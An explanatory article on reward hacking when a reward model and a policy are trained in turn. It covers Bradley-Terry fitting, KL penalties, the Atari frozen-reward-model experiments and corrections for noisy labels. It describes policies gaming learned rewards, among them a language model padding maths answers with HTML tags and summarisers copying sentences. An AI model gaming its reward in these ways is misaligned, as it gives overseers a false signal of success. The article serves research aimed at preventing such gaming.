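# Reward hacking and noisy labels when a reward model and a policy are trained in turn

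## How a reward model and a policy are trained in turn

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. Engineers train it on judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which performs the task, such as playing a game, moving a robot or answering questions. When people supply the judgements, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where people can recognise success but cannot write a formula for it, such as writing a good summary or making a simulated robot do a backflip.

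The policy is trained on the reward model's score, called the learned reward, as a substitute for the true reward, which is what the designers want maximised. The two never match exactly, so a policy that trains long enough on the learned reward can drift towards behaviour that scores well but fails at the task. This is called reward hacking. It comes partly from behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and partly from label noise, meaning judgements that differ from the intended ones. Refitting the reward model to the policy's newer behaviour can remove the reward model's errors, but in some settings it entrenches them.

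### The loop

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch and grade. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people to judge less than 1% of what the policy did and leaving the rest to a reward model. In outline, their procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy acts, and the system records what it does.
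2. The system cuts pairs of short clips from the recordings. A person says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The policy's new behaviour supplies the next clips, and the loop starts again.

The clips lasted one or two seconds and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, so about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. For a language model, a prompt replaces the game and written responses replace the clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four responses at a time and asked for the best. They had first tried asking for numerical grades, but people could not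 give fine-grained grades consistently.

A round is one pass through labelling, fitting the reward model and training the policy. A frozen reward model is one that stays fixed while the policy trains on it.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next state. The aim is to find a policy, a probability distribution over actions in each state, that maximizes expected total reward. Language models are usually trained with a simpler version, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a single reward follows. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this version in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

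Many of the algorithms used to train the policy are policy-gradient methods. The simplest, REINFORCE, draws several responses from the policy, compares each one's reward with a baseline such as their average, and adjusts the policy's weights to make responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF systems, also limits how much any one update can change the probabilities. Because these methods rely only on the reward, they cannot distinguish a response that deserved a high reward from one that received it through a scoring error. They also learn only from responses that the policy produces.

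### From comparisons to a score

To turn comparisons into a score, researchers assume a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference in reward:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of first − reward of second)))

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A clip's reward in the formula is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

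The reward model is then fitted by logistic regression, with a neural network computing the rewards. For each comparison, the model assigns a probability to the judge's choice, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the judge prefers the response with the higher reward and 2.13 when the judge prefers the other. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. If 73% of judges prefer one response to another, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the preferred response's reward is about 1 higher.

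Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so researchers shift and rescale the scores before they train a policy on them. When judgements are unanimous, the loss keeps falling however large the difference between scores becomes. Christiano and colleagues limited this growth partly by regularisation and partly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted preference between 5% and 95%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

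### The KL penalty

The loss counts errors only on pairs that someone has labelled. Once the policy changes, its behaviour no longer resembles those pairs, and this difference is the distribution shift. One remedy is to label the new behaviour and refit. Another, cheaper one is to keep the policy close to where it started by subtracting a charge from the reward:

reward for training = learned reward − beta × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

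The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The constant beta sets the penalty per nat. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the term keeps the policy varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, it also kept the text coherent.

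With this charge in place the best possible policy has a closed form. It gives each response a weight equal to

starting probability × exp(learned reward / beta)

and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. To see why, call that policy the target. The objective, mean learned reward minus beta times the divergence from the start, equals a constant minus beta times the divergence from the target. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the target wins. A large beta leaves the policy near its start. As beta approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those that the starting policy can produce at all, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

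The penalty also slows learning, and several recent projects have dropped it for tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule checks the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics problems, starting from 37.5% correct. With a rule-based reward, it reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When a small language model graded the answers instead, accuracy rose to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it. Policies in such runs filled their answers with brackets and HTML tags, which raised the grades. The penalty mattered much less for a policy a third of the size, which reached 24.2% with it and 20.7% without. These results suggest that dropping the penalty is safe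 when a rule checks the answers, but that with an imperfect grader it can, though does not always, make accuracy collapse.

### Four sources of failure

When a policy trained in this way does badly, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, distinguish four possible causes:

- the reward model fits badly;
- the agent optimises badly, so that it fails to maximise even the learned reward;
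- some labels are wrong;
- the judge wants something other than the true reward.

Many experiments use simulated judges, programs that read the true reward and supply the labels, because this eliminates wrong labels and mismatched judges.

A reward model can predict every label correctly and still be wrong about behaviour that no label covers. Liu and colleagues explain that a small average error offers little reassurance, because optimisation concentrates on the places where the reward model overestimates. Reward models also lose accuracy quickly on unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly on familiar responses and 65.7% after the experimenters replaced some of the words at random.

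Poor optimisation is easy to overlook because mean reward may still be rising. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting policy needs at most six tries, on average, to produce a best response. REINFORCE still needs exponentially many steps to get close to the maximum reward, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty of any strength. Each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its current probability. A common, fairly good response therefore gains probability faster than a rarer, better one, which becomes so unlikely that it contributes almost nothing to training. Mean reward rises throughout this process and then stalls. Huang, Jiang and colleagues built this worst case for a proof, but they expect the effect in practice too.

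Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference policy periodically, so that the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the latest reset instead of from the original one. In theory, k completed stages have the same ideal end point as a single stage with beta divided by k, because each stage multiplies the weight on each response by exp(learned reward / beta) again. In practice, no fixed value of beta matched the resets. When they trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, a larger reward model, used as the judge, scored its summaries above the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with a fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. They attribute the gain to long training between resets, which they say settles the policy in regions where the reward model is more accurate, rather than to faster optimisation. One of their four models did no better with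 resets.

Wrong labels are common. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The labellers they hired agreed with them 38% of the time on whether a text was positive and happy, and 46% of the time on summaries. Not all of this disagreement is error, since many of the texts were nearly equal in quality, but a reward model still has to learn from these labels.

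In the same project, the labellers' preferences differed from what the researchers wanted. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and the labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that at least some labellers had been checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers refitted the reward model on fresh labels nineteen times during training, but the copying remained because the new labels came from the same judges, who still rewarded it.

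### A worked example

A small calculation shows how an error in the reward model grows under optimisation. It assumes perfect optimisation, correct labels and a judge whose preferences exactly match the true reward, so any error must come from the reward model.

A policy can do three things, A, B and C, with true rewards 5, 3 and 0. It starts by doing A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Labellers compare pairs of its behaviour, none of which includes C. With fifty random pairs, the chance of this is 37%. The reward model learns the correct rewards for A and B, 5 and 3, and correctly predicts that labellers will prefer A to B 88% of the time. The data don't constrain the reward for C, and the model assigns it 6.

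The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then gives these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 4.03 | 3.97 | 0 |
| beta = 1 | 84.2% | 11.2% | 4.6% | 4.82 | 4.55 | 0.34 |
| beta = 0.5 | 85.8% | 1.5% | 12.7% | 5.10 | 4.34 | 0.73 |
| beta = 0.3 | 64.0% | 0.1% | 35.9% | 5.36 | 3.20 | 1.44 |
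| beta = 0.2 | 25.2% | under 0.1% | 74.8% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 3.05 |

Mild optimisation helps, because most of the probability that leaves B goes to A. Once beta falls below about 0.85, lowering it further does harm, because the true reward falls even as the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation and have since measured it in real models. This reversal depends on how probable C is relative to A. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the ratio of two behaviours' probabilities at the optimum as their starting ratio times exp(difference in learned reward / beta). For C against A, that is 0.02 × exp(1 / beta). C starts out fifty times rarer than A, but the learned reward wrongly scores it one point higher, so C becomes more probable than A once beta drops below 0.26.

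At beta = 0.2, the policy does C so often that 38% of random pairs compare C with A, and judges prefer A in more than 99% of those. If refitting the reward model on these comparisons lowers C's learned reward to 0, optimising again from the original starting policy with beta = 0.2 produces A more than 99.9% of the time and a mean true reward of almost 5. With beta = 1, the mean true reward is only 4.77, because the penalty still limits how far the policy can move even though the learned reward no longer has an error to exploit.

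Distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to harm here. The nearly perfect policy is 0.69 nats from the start, about as far as the mediocre one at beta = 0.5. The penalty applies equally to all movement, whereas refitting the reward model corrects the specific error. The refit works only because the judge labelled C correctly. A judge who liked C would have confirmed the score of 6. A real policy also has far more than three behaviours, and further training may lead it to another one that nobody has labelled, so the loop is repeated.

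### When to refit, on what, and from where

One difference between training schemes that use this loop is when they refit the reward model. Christiano and colleagues gathered labels, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model at intervals, and compared the result with using a reward model fitted only to the starting policy's output. Labellers preferred the summaries produced with refitting 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news, but the two methods did equally well on simple changes of style. Refitting during training complicated the software, and bad labels were discovered only after they had been used in training. Ziegler and colleagues recommended instead collecting a batch of labels, fitting the reward model, training the policy with that model frozen, and then repeating the cycle with new labels.

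Designers also choose which comparisons to use for each refit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists three options: the newest comparisons alone, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round. In the example, the policy does B about once in 90,000 times at beta = 0.2. The newest comparisons would therefore contain almost no examples of B, and a reward model fitted only to them would leave B's score as unconstrained as C's once was. Designers can also combine the reward models from successive rounds, by averaging their scores or by taking the lowest.

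Finally, each round needs a starting point for the policy. Restarting from the original model discards whatever the policy learned in the last round, including unwanted behaviour. Continuing from the latest policy keeps what it learned, but that policy may have behaviour that later training cannot undo, or may have lost the variety it needs to learn anything new. Wolf and colleagues also consider interpolating between the policy's weights from before and after the last round.

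## Atari, 2017 and 2018: frozen reward models compared with ones updated during play

Two studies of Atari games tested whether fresh labels stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. Atari games are useful for this test because each keeps a score that can serve as the true reward. Both teams covered the score on the screen so that neither the policy nor the reward model could read it. They then used the score to check whether behaviour that the reward model rated highly also earned points. In many runs, a simulated judge also used the score to label the clips, producing what researchers call synthetic labels.

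### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected labels and fitted the reward model in three asynchronous processes. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy trained on it, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which they considered robust to a changing reward.

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps and used about 5,500 comparisons. The first 500 came from an untrained policy's play, and the labelling rate fell as training went on. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that those on new kinds of play would carry enough weight.

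To test whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version with all 5,000 labels collected at the beginning. It performed poorly because the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised this part behaved strangely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit the ball past the other's paddle, some policies avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally repeated endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player misses most balls. Clips of its play show many lost points and very few won ones, so the reward model learns that missing is bad but almost nothing about the value of winning a point. The team concluded that labelling has to continue while the policy trains.

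That comparison used a reward model fitted to the policy's early play. It doesn't show whether a reward model would be safe to freeze after a full run of updates. Ibarz and colleagues tested that the following year.

### The 2018 training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues used nine games. Six came from the earlier study: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore, and a policy that starts from random play seldom scores points in them. They therefore gave the policy demonstrations of each game, three to nine recorded episodes played by an expert game tester.

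The policy also used a different learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations. It estimates the total future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. An extra term in its loss pushes the estimate for the tester's action above the others by a fixed margin. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches. It then plays, and the annotator, a person or a program, compares 500 pairs of clips from that play.
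2. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches. In some runs the system adds 1,000 automatic labels, each ranking a clip from the demonstrations above a clip of the policy's play.
3. The policy trains on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
4. The main loop runs for 500 iterations. In each one, the policy trains for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The system picks random pairs of clips from that play, the annotator labels them, and the reward model trains for 6,250 batches on all the labels so far.

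Each clip lasts 25 steps of four game frames each, or 1.7 seconds. Each refit of the reward model uses 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons, for a total of 100,000 draws from the stored labels.

Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. With both demonstrations and preferences, it outscored pure imitation of the tester in every game except Private Eye, where adding preferences badly hurt performance unless the automatic labels were included.

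### The label schedule

The full schedule had 6,800 labels: the initial 500, and 6,300 more spread over the main loop. Their rate fell roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of steps so far. Summed over the 500 iterations, this fraction comes to about 120. Dividing 6,300 by 120 gives the constant in front:

labels per iteration ≈ 52 × 5 million / (T + 5 million)

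| Steps so far | Labels per iteration | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 500 |
| 5 million | 26 | 2,300 |
| 10 million | 17 | 3,400 |
| 25 million | 9 | 5,200 |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,800 |

Half of all the labels therefore arrive in the first fifth of the run. Christiano and colleagues, who had used the same formula, described it as a balance between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the policy reaches new situations.

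Near the end of a run, the five labelled pairs of clips in each iteration show only 250 of the policy's 100,000 steps, or 0.25%, compared with 2.6% at the start. If the policy finds an exploit then and spends a tenth of its time on it, about one of the five random pairs will compare the exploit with ordinary play. If it spends only a hundredth of its time on the exploit, such a pair will appear about once in ten iterations, or a million steps. The schedule will therefore usually miss an exploit until it becomes common.

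### Stored experience and the scale of the reward

The policy-gradient methods of 2017 learn from recent play and then discard it. Deep Q-learning reuses old play, which makes a changing reward more troublesome. Ibarz and colleagues kept the latest million steps in a store called a replay buffer, along with all the demonstrations. In its simplest form, the algorithm draws a stored step and moves its estimate for the action towards this target:

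reward for the step + 0.99 × highest estimate at the next step

Ibarz and colleagues stored no rewards in the buffer. Instead, the current reward model scored each batch when the algorithm drew it. They did this because rewards saved at the time of play would have mixed the scores of about ten successive reward models over a million steps. The demonstrations, which never leave the buffer, would have kept the nearly random scores of an untrained network. With rescoring, when a refit lowers the score of an exploit, the reward falls on every stored instance at once, and the policy need not repeat the behaviour to unlearn it. The estimates of future reward still need some further training to reflect the change.

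The discount factor of 0.99 also means that small scoring errors can add up to something worth exploiting. A behaviour that earns an undeserved 0.05 per step, repeated indefinitely, adds 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 to the discounted return. For example, if a reward model gives credit for approaching an object as well as for collecting it, a policy can gain by repeatedly approaching and backing away. Ibarz and colleagues found that their learned rewards generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. They thought the imprecise timing of these rewards made some of the games exploitable.

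Refitting a reward model can also change its scale. For example, it can double all the differences in reward between clips while keeping their ranking the same. The policy's estimates of future reward would then be half the size they should be, and the fixed margin of 1 that favours the tester's actions would count for half as much relative to the reward. To prevent this, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model every 100,000 steps to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by trial and reported that this value mattered for stable training.

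### The frozen-model test

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch for 50 million steps. Although the new policy had a finished reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than policies trained alongside a changing reward model in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in three.

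The table compares this result with the scores from the full schedule with automatic labels and with the same algorithm's scores when it trained directly on the game score.

| Game | Score with the reward model updated during play | Score when trained on the game score | New policy on the frozen reward model, compared with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | much worse |
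| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | much worse |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | not significantly better |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | not significantly better |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | not significantly better |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | not significantly better |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | not significantly better |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | not significantly better |

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies found loopholes in the frozen reward model. Their learned reward climbed steeply while their game scores collapsed and did not recover. When the reward model received new labels during play, the score sometimes dropped as the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues explained that once an exploit makes up a significant part of the policy's play, it appears in the clips, and the annotator can mark it down. They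 found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback during training effectively prevents it in Atari.

However, updating the reward model did not guarantee good play. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface for air, and the policy never learned to do so under any of the training schemes. The penalty for ending a game was small compared with the points available from staying down and shooting. Comparisons also convey the size of a difference poorly, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. More comparisons would not have fixed this quickly, even though each label was correct.

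### How well the test supports the conclusion

Unlike the updated runs, the frozen runs received no new labels, and each used a reward model that had learned from clips of a different policy. A new policy makes different mistakes and explores different parts of the game, so it can reach situations that no label covers, even if the reward model works well for the policy it was trained with.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons, and varied how long the policy trained between labelling sessions. The original policy ran better with 8 million total training steps than with 1 million, but new policies trained on its finished reward model ran worse. Almost all the clips from the longer training showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward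 model therefore learned little about the stages between bad running and good, which made it a poor guide for new policies. The effect did not appear in a simple grid world.

This explanation only partly fits the Atari results. Half of the Atari labels were gathered in the first fifth of training, so early play was well covered. The new Atari policies' scores also fell when they found a loophole, whereas a policy with poor guidance would have struggled from the start.

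Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues comes closer. In a grid of two rooms, the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few labels covered the outer room, and single reward networks gave some of its squares scores that were too high. Some new policies moved to those squares and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one, because the networks' errors partly cancelled out. Christiano and colleagues had also averaged several networks, but Ibarz and colleagues used only one, because choosing clips by the networks' disagreement had not helped and had slowed the refits. Averaging might have made their frozen reward models harder to exploit, though McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have different causes from those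 in their small environments.

During joint training, each version of the reward model also guided the policy for only 100,000 steps before a refit replaced it. The frozen version guided a policy for 50 million steps, 500 times as long. A more recent experiment suggests that the length of optimisation matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from flawed hand-written rewards, learned corrections from synthetic comparisons, then froze the corrected rewards and trained new policies from different random starting points. These policies performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, so a frozen reward can work for a policy it was not fitted to. With longer training, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually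 deteriorated in insulin dosing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

A better control in Atari would have been to continue training the same policy from partway through a run, once with the reward model frozen and once with it still learning from new labels. That would have separated the effect of stopping the labels from the effect of changing the policy.

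The evidence from the Atari test is also limited. Each game's result rests on one reward model, and the published curves that show learned reward rising while the score falls use one random seed per game. The reward model was chosen from the best run, which should have favoured the frozen condition and so makes the three collapses more convincing. But all three occurred in the games chosen for being hard to explore, and the results do not establish that freezing does harm in the other six.

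The claim about keeping a person in the loop is the least supported by the data, because in most runs the annotator was a program that made no mistakes and labelled clips immediately after each iteration. People labelled clips about every six hours, and the policy trained for roughly 12 iterations, or 1.2 million steps, in between. They also mislabelled some clips and sometimes rewarded goals other than the score. The experiments provide good evidence that correct labels on a policy's current behaviour can remove exploits that a frozen reward model would leave in place, but much less evidence about whether slower, less accurate human labels can do the same.

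### How later work changed the schedule

Later research on simulated robots kept the loop but tried to use fewer labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) collected comparisons in sessions at fixed intervals instead of continuously. For a simulated walker, the annotator compared 140 pairs every 20,000 steps, about 13 times the highest rate in the Atari schedule. At that rate, a budget of 1,400 labels runs out after ten sessions, or within about 200,000 steps, and the reward model is in effect frozen for any further training.

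PEBBLE also dropped the demonstrations. For the first 10,000 steps, the policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour that a person can usefully compare. After each refit, the system rescores the entire replay buffer with the new reward model, which serves the same purpose as scoring each batch when it is drawn. Rescoring improved performance considerably in a test on a four-legged robot. With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks.

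*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the same preliminary exploration to a reimplementation of the 2017 method. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, so its gain did not come only from the varied early behaviour.

PEBBLE's developers also ran an experiment with human labels, which they supplied themselves. A simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A walker trained on 200 human comparisons learned to walk on both. This supports the idea that people can steer a policy away from an exploit they can see. But the reward that failed was a hand-written formula, not a frozen reward model, so the experiment does not compare frozen and updated reward models.

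Rescoring the buffer has since become common. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, also rescored it and added protection against two kinds of overconfidence. They softened the labels, so that the reward model is no longer trained to predict a preference with certainty. They also held the policy close to a second, cautious estimate of future reward, based only on actions already in the buffer. Their method outperformed PEBBLE, most clearly when labels were scarce. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) combines rescoring with a schedule like the one from 2017, with frequent feedback early in training and less later.

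PEBBLE also changed which behaviour gets labelled. The 2018 protocol took clips from the latest iteration's play, while PEBBLE drew them from the whole buffer, including behaviour the policy had long since stopped producing. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that, in a simple navigation task, the selected clips often showed places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips may improve the reward model overall, but they do little for the policy in training. Hu and colleagues went back to labelling recent behaviour and trained the policy more often on recent experience, which raised performance for the same number of labels. When they took 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer instead, performance on walking and running tasks declined.

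This makes each label more useful to the current policy, but it may also make the reward model less reusable. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate only around one policy's behaviour failed when used to train new policies. Developers can accept that limitation if they plan to keep updating the reward model. If they plan to freeze it and train other policies on it, they also need labels on behaviour that the current policy has stopped producing or never tried.

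## Atari again: what wrong and misjudged labels do to the learned reward

In the frozen-model test, a program labelled the clips from the game score without error. Ibarz and colleagues also trained policies on labels from people and on simulated labels with a set share of errors. These runs help to separate two kinds of label noise. Random mistakes, such as slips of attention, can fall on any clip in either direction, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Systematic mistakes recur on the same kind of clip because the judge is applying a different standard from the intended one, so collecting more labels from that judge only reinforces them.

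### Human labels in the Atari games

The human judges were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and they were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In most games, policies trained on their labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the human mistake rate at 5% to 10%. To measure the effect of this rate alone, they made the simulated judge mislabel clips at various rates, with the same demonstrations and label schedule as in the human runs. Rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

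The likely reason is that points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. Most random pairs of clips contain none, so the correct label is "equal" and carries little information. If 5% of the 6,800 pairs contained a point, 340 labels would be informative. A judge who wrongly picked a winner in 10% of the other pairs would add about 650 meaningless preferences, nearly twice as many.

Random mistakes explain only part of the shortfall, because the judges also wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips where the character died, although the game takes no points off for dying, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more learned reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit when play restarted. Judges also favoured clips where the policy seemed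 to be exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage it, but these labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

In these cases the problem was the judges' standard, which the reward model had learned fairly well. The same was true of the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries. Still, extra human labels improved the Pong score considerably, so too few labels or random mistakes must have caused some of the shortfall there.

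In Q*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, human labellers failed to distinguish clips with one newly covered tile from clips with two, but the learned reward still tracked the score well across 1,000 steps. The comparison between reward models trained on human and simulated labels uses only one human-labelled run per game, so small differences between them mean little.

### What a flip rate does to the learned reward

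The effect of purely random mistakes can be worked out exactly. Let p be the chance that a careful judge prefers the first clip, and let e be the flip rate, the share of labels recorded the wrong way round. A label favours the first clip if the judge preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the judge preferred the second and a flip did occur:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

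With e = 0.1, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.82. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to simulate noisy judges. As long as e is below one half, the better clip still wins more than half of its comparisons. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that a uniform flip rate only rescales and shifts the share of wrong predictions. With enough labels, the reward model that ranks pairs best on noisy labels is therefore also the best on clean ones.

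However, the margins shrink, and large ones shrink most. The table shows the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model infers from unlimited noisy labels on a single pair.

| True difference in reward | Learned difference, e = 0.1 | Learned difference, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

With 10% of labels flipped, the learned difference in reward between two outcomes cannot exceed 2.2, because even a unanimous preference appears as 90%. This limit can change which move a policy that maximises average reward prefers. Suppose cautious play earns 0, while a risky move gains 1 point 80% of the time and loses 8 points 20% of the time. The risky move is worth −0.8 on average. If judges compare each outcome with cautious play and 10% of their labels are flipped, the learned rewards are +0.78 and −2.19, and the risky move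 appears to be worth +0.18. The policy therefore takes the risk, even though the learned rewards still rank every pair of outcomes correctly.

### Why the policy finds the mistakes

With few labels per behaviour, the learned reward can rank behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose a policy can do one good thing and 20 bad ones. Judges compare each bad behaviour once with the good one, and each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 labels are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one bad behaviour gets a higher score than the good one.

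On average, only two of the 20 labels are wrong, so the reward model's accuracy seems good at 90%. But a policy that maximises the score chooses whichever behaviour the wrong labels have given the highest score. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns about each behaviour separately. A neural network that recognises what the bad behaviours have in common can partly correct for an isolated wrong label.

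The simplest remedy is to have several people label each pair. If three people judge each pair and the majority decides, the error rate per pair falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that some bad behaviour is overrated falls to 43%. With five judges, that chance falls to 16%, but this takes 100 labels instead of 20.

Labelling again after the policy has moved takes fewer labels. Once the policy has settled on an overrated behaviour, the majority of five new judgements of that behaviour alone is right 99% of the time. The policy may then move to a second overrated behaviour, but there are usually only a couple. This supports repeated labelling and refitting even when judges are careless, provided their mistakes are independent.

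A majority vote discards how close the vote was. Kim and colleagues instead use the share of votes as a soft label and penalise the policy for strong preferences where the votes are split. Their method makes no correction when a pair has only one label, because one vote can't show disagreement. It also doesn't help when all the judges agree on the wrong answer, as three contractors might have if they all liked to see the ball hit.

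Judges can also decline to choose. In B-Pref, the benchmark of simulated robots introduced earlier, Lee and colleagues tested one judge that always named the clip with the higher true reward and others that skipped some pairs or called close pairs equal. On a four-legged walking task, the policies trained by the other judges did better than those trained by the judge that always chose.

### Allowing for mistakes in the loss

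Like Christiano and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. They therefore fitted 0.9P + 0.05 to the labels instead of P, where P is the preference predicted from the rewards. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so this is the flip-rate formula with an error rate of e = 0.05, which is at the lower end of the human mistake rate they observed.

The allowance reduces the effect of a wrong label that contradicts strong evidence. If the reward model already favours the right clip by 4 points, a wrong label has a gradient of 0.98 under the ordinary loss, close to the maximum of 1, but only 0.24 with the allowance. If the reward model has no other evidence about a behaviour and scores the two clips equally, the gradient is 0.50 without the allowance and 0.45 with it. A wrong label about a rarely labelled behaviour therefore keeps almost its full effect.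 These are the mistakes that matter in the example of 20 behaviours.

A second approach corrects the loss for a known flip rate. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the method, which Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. When both kinds of flip are equally likely, it is:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let L be the loss on the true label and M the loss on the opposite one. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is right, and the numerator is (1 − e)L − eM. With probability e it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − e)M − eL. When the two cases are averaged by probability, the M terms cancel and (1 − 2e)L remains, so dividing by 1 − 2e gives L. Training on noisy labels with this correction therefore lowers, on average, the same loss as training on clean ones, and the margins return to their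 true size.

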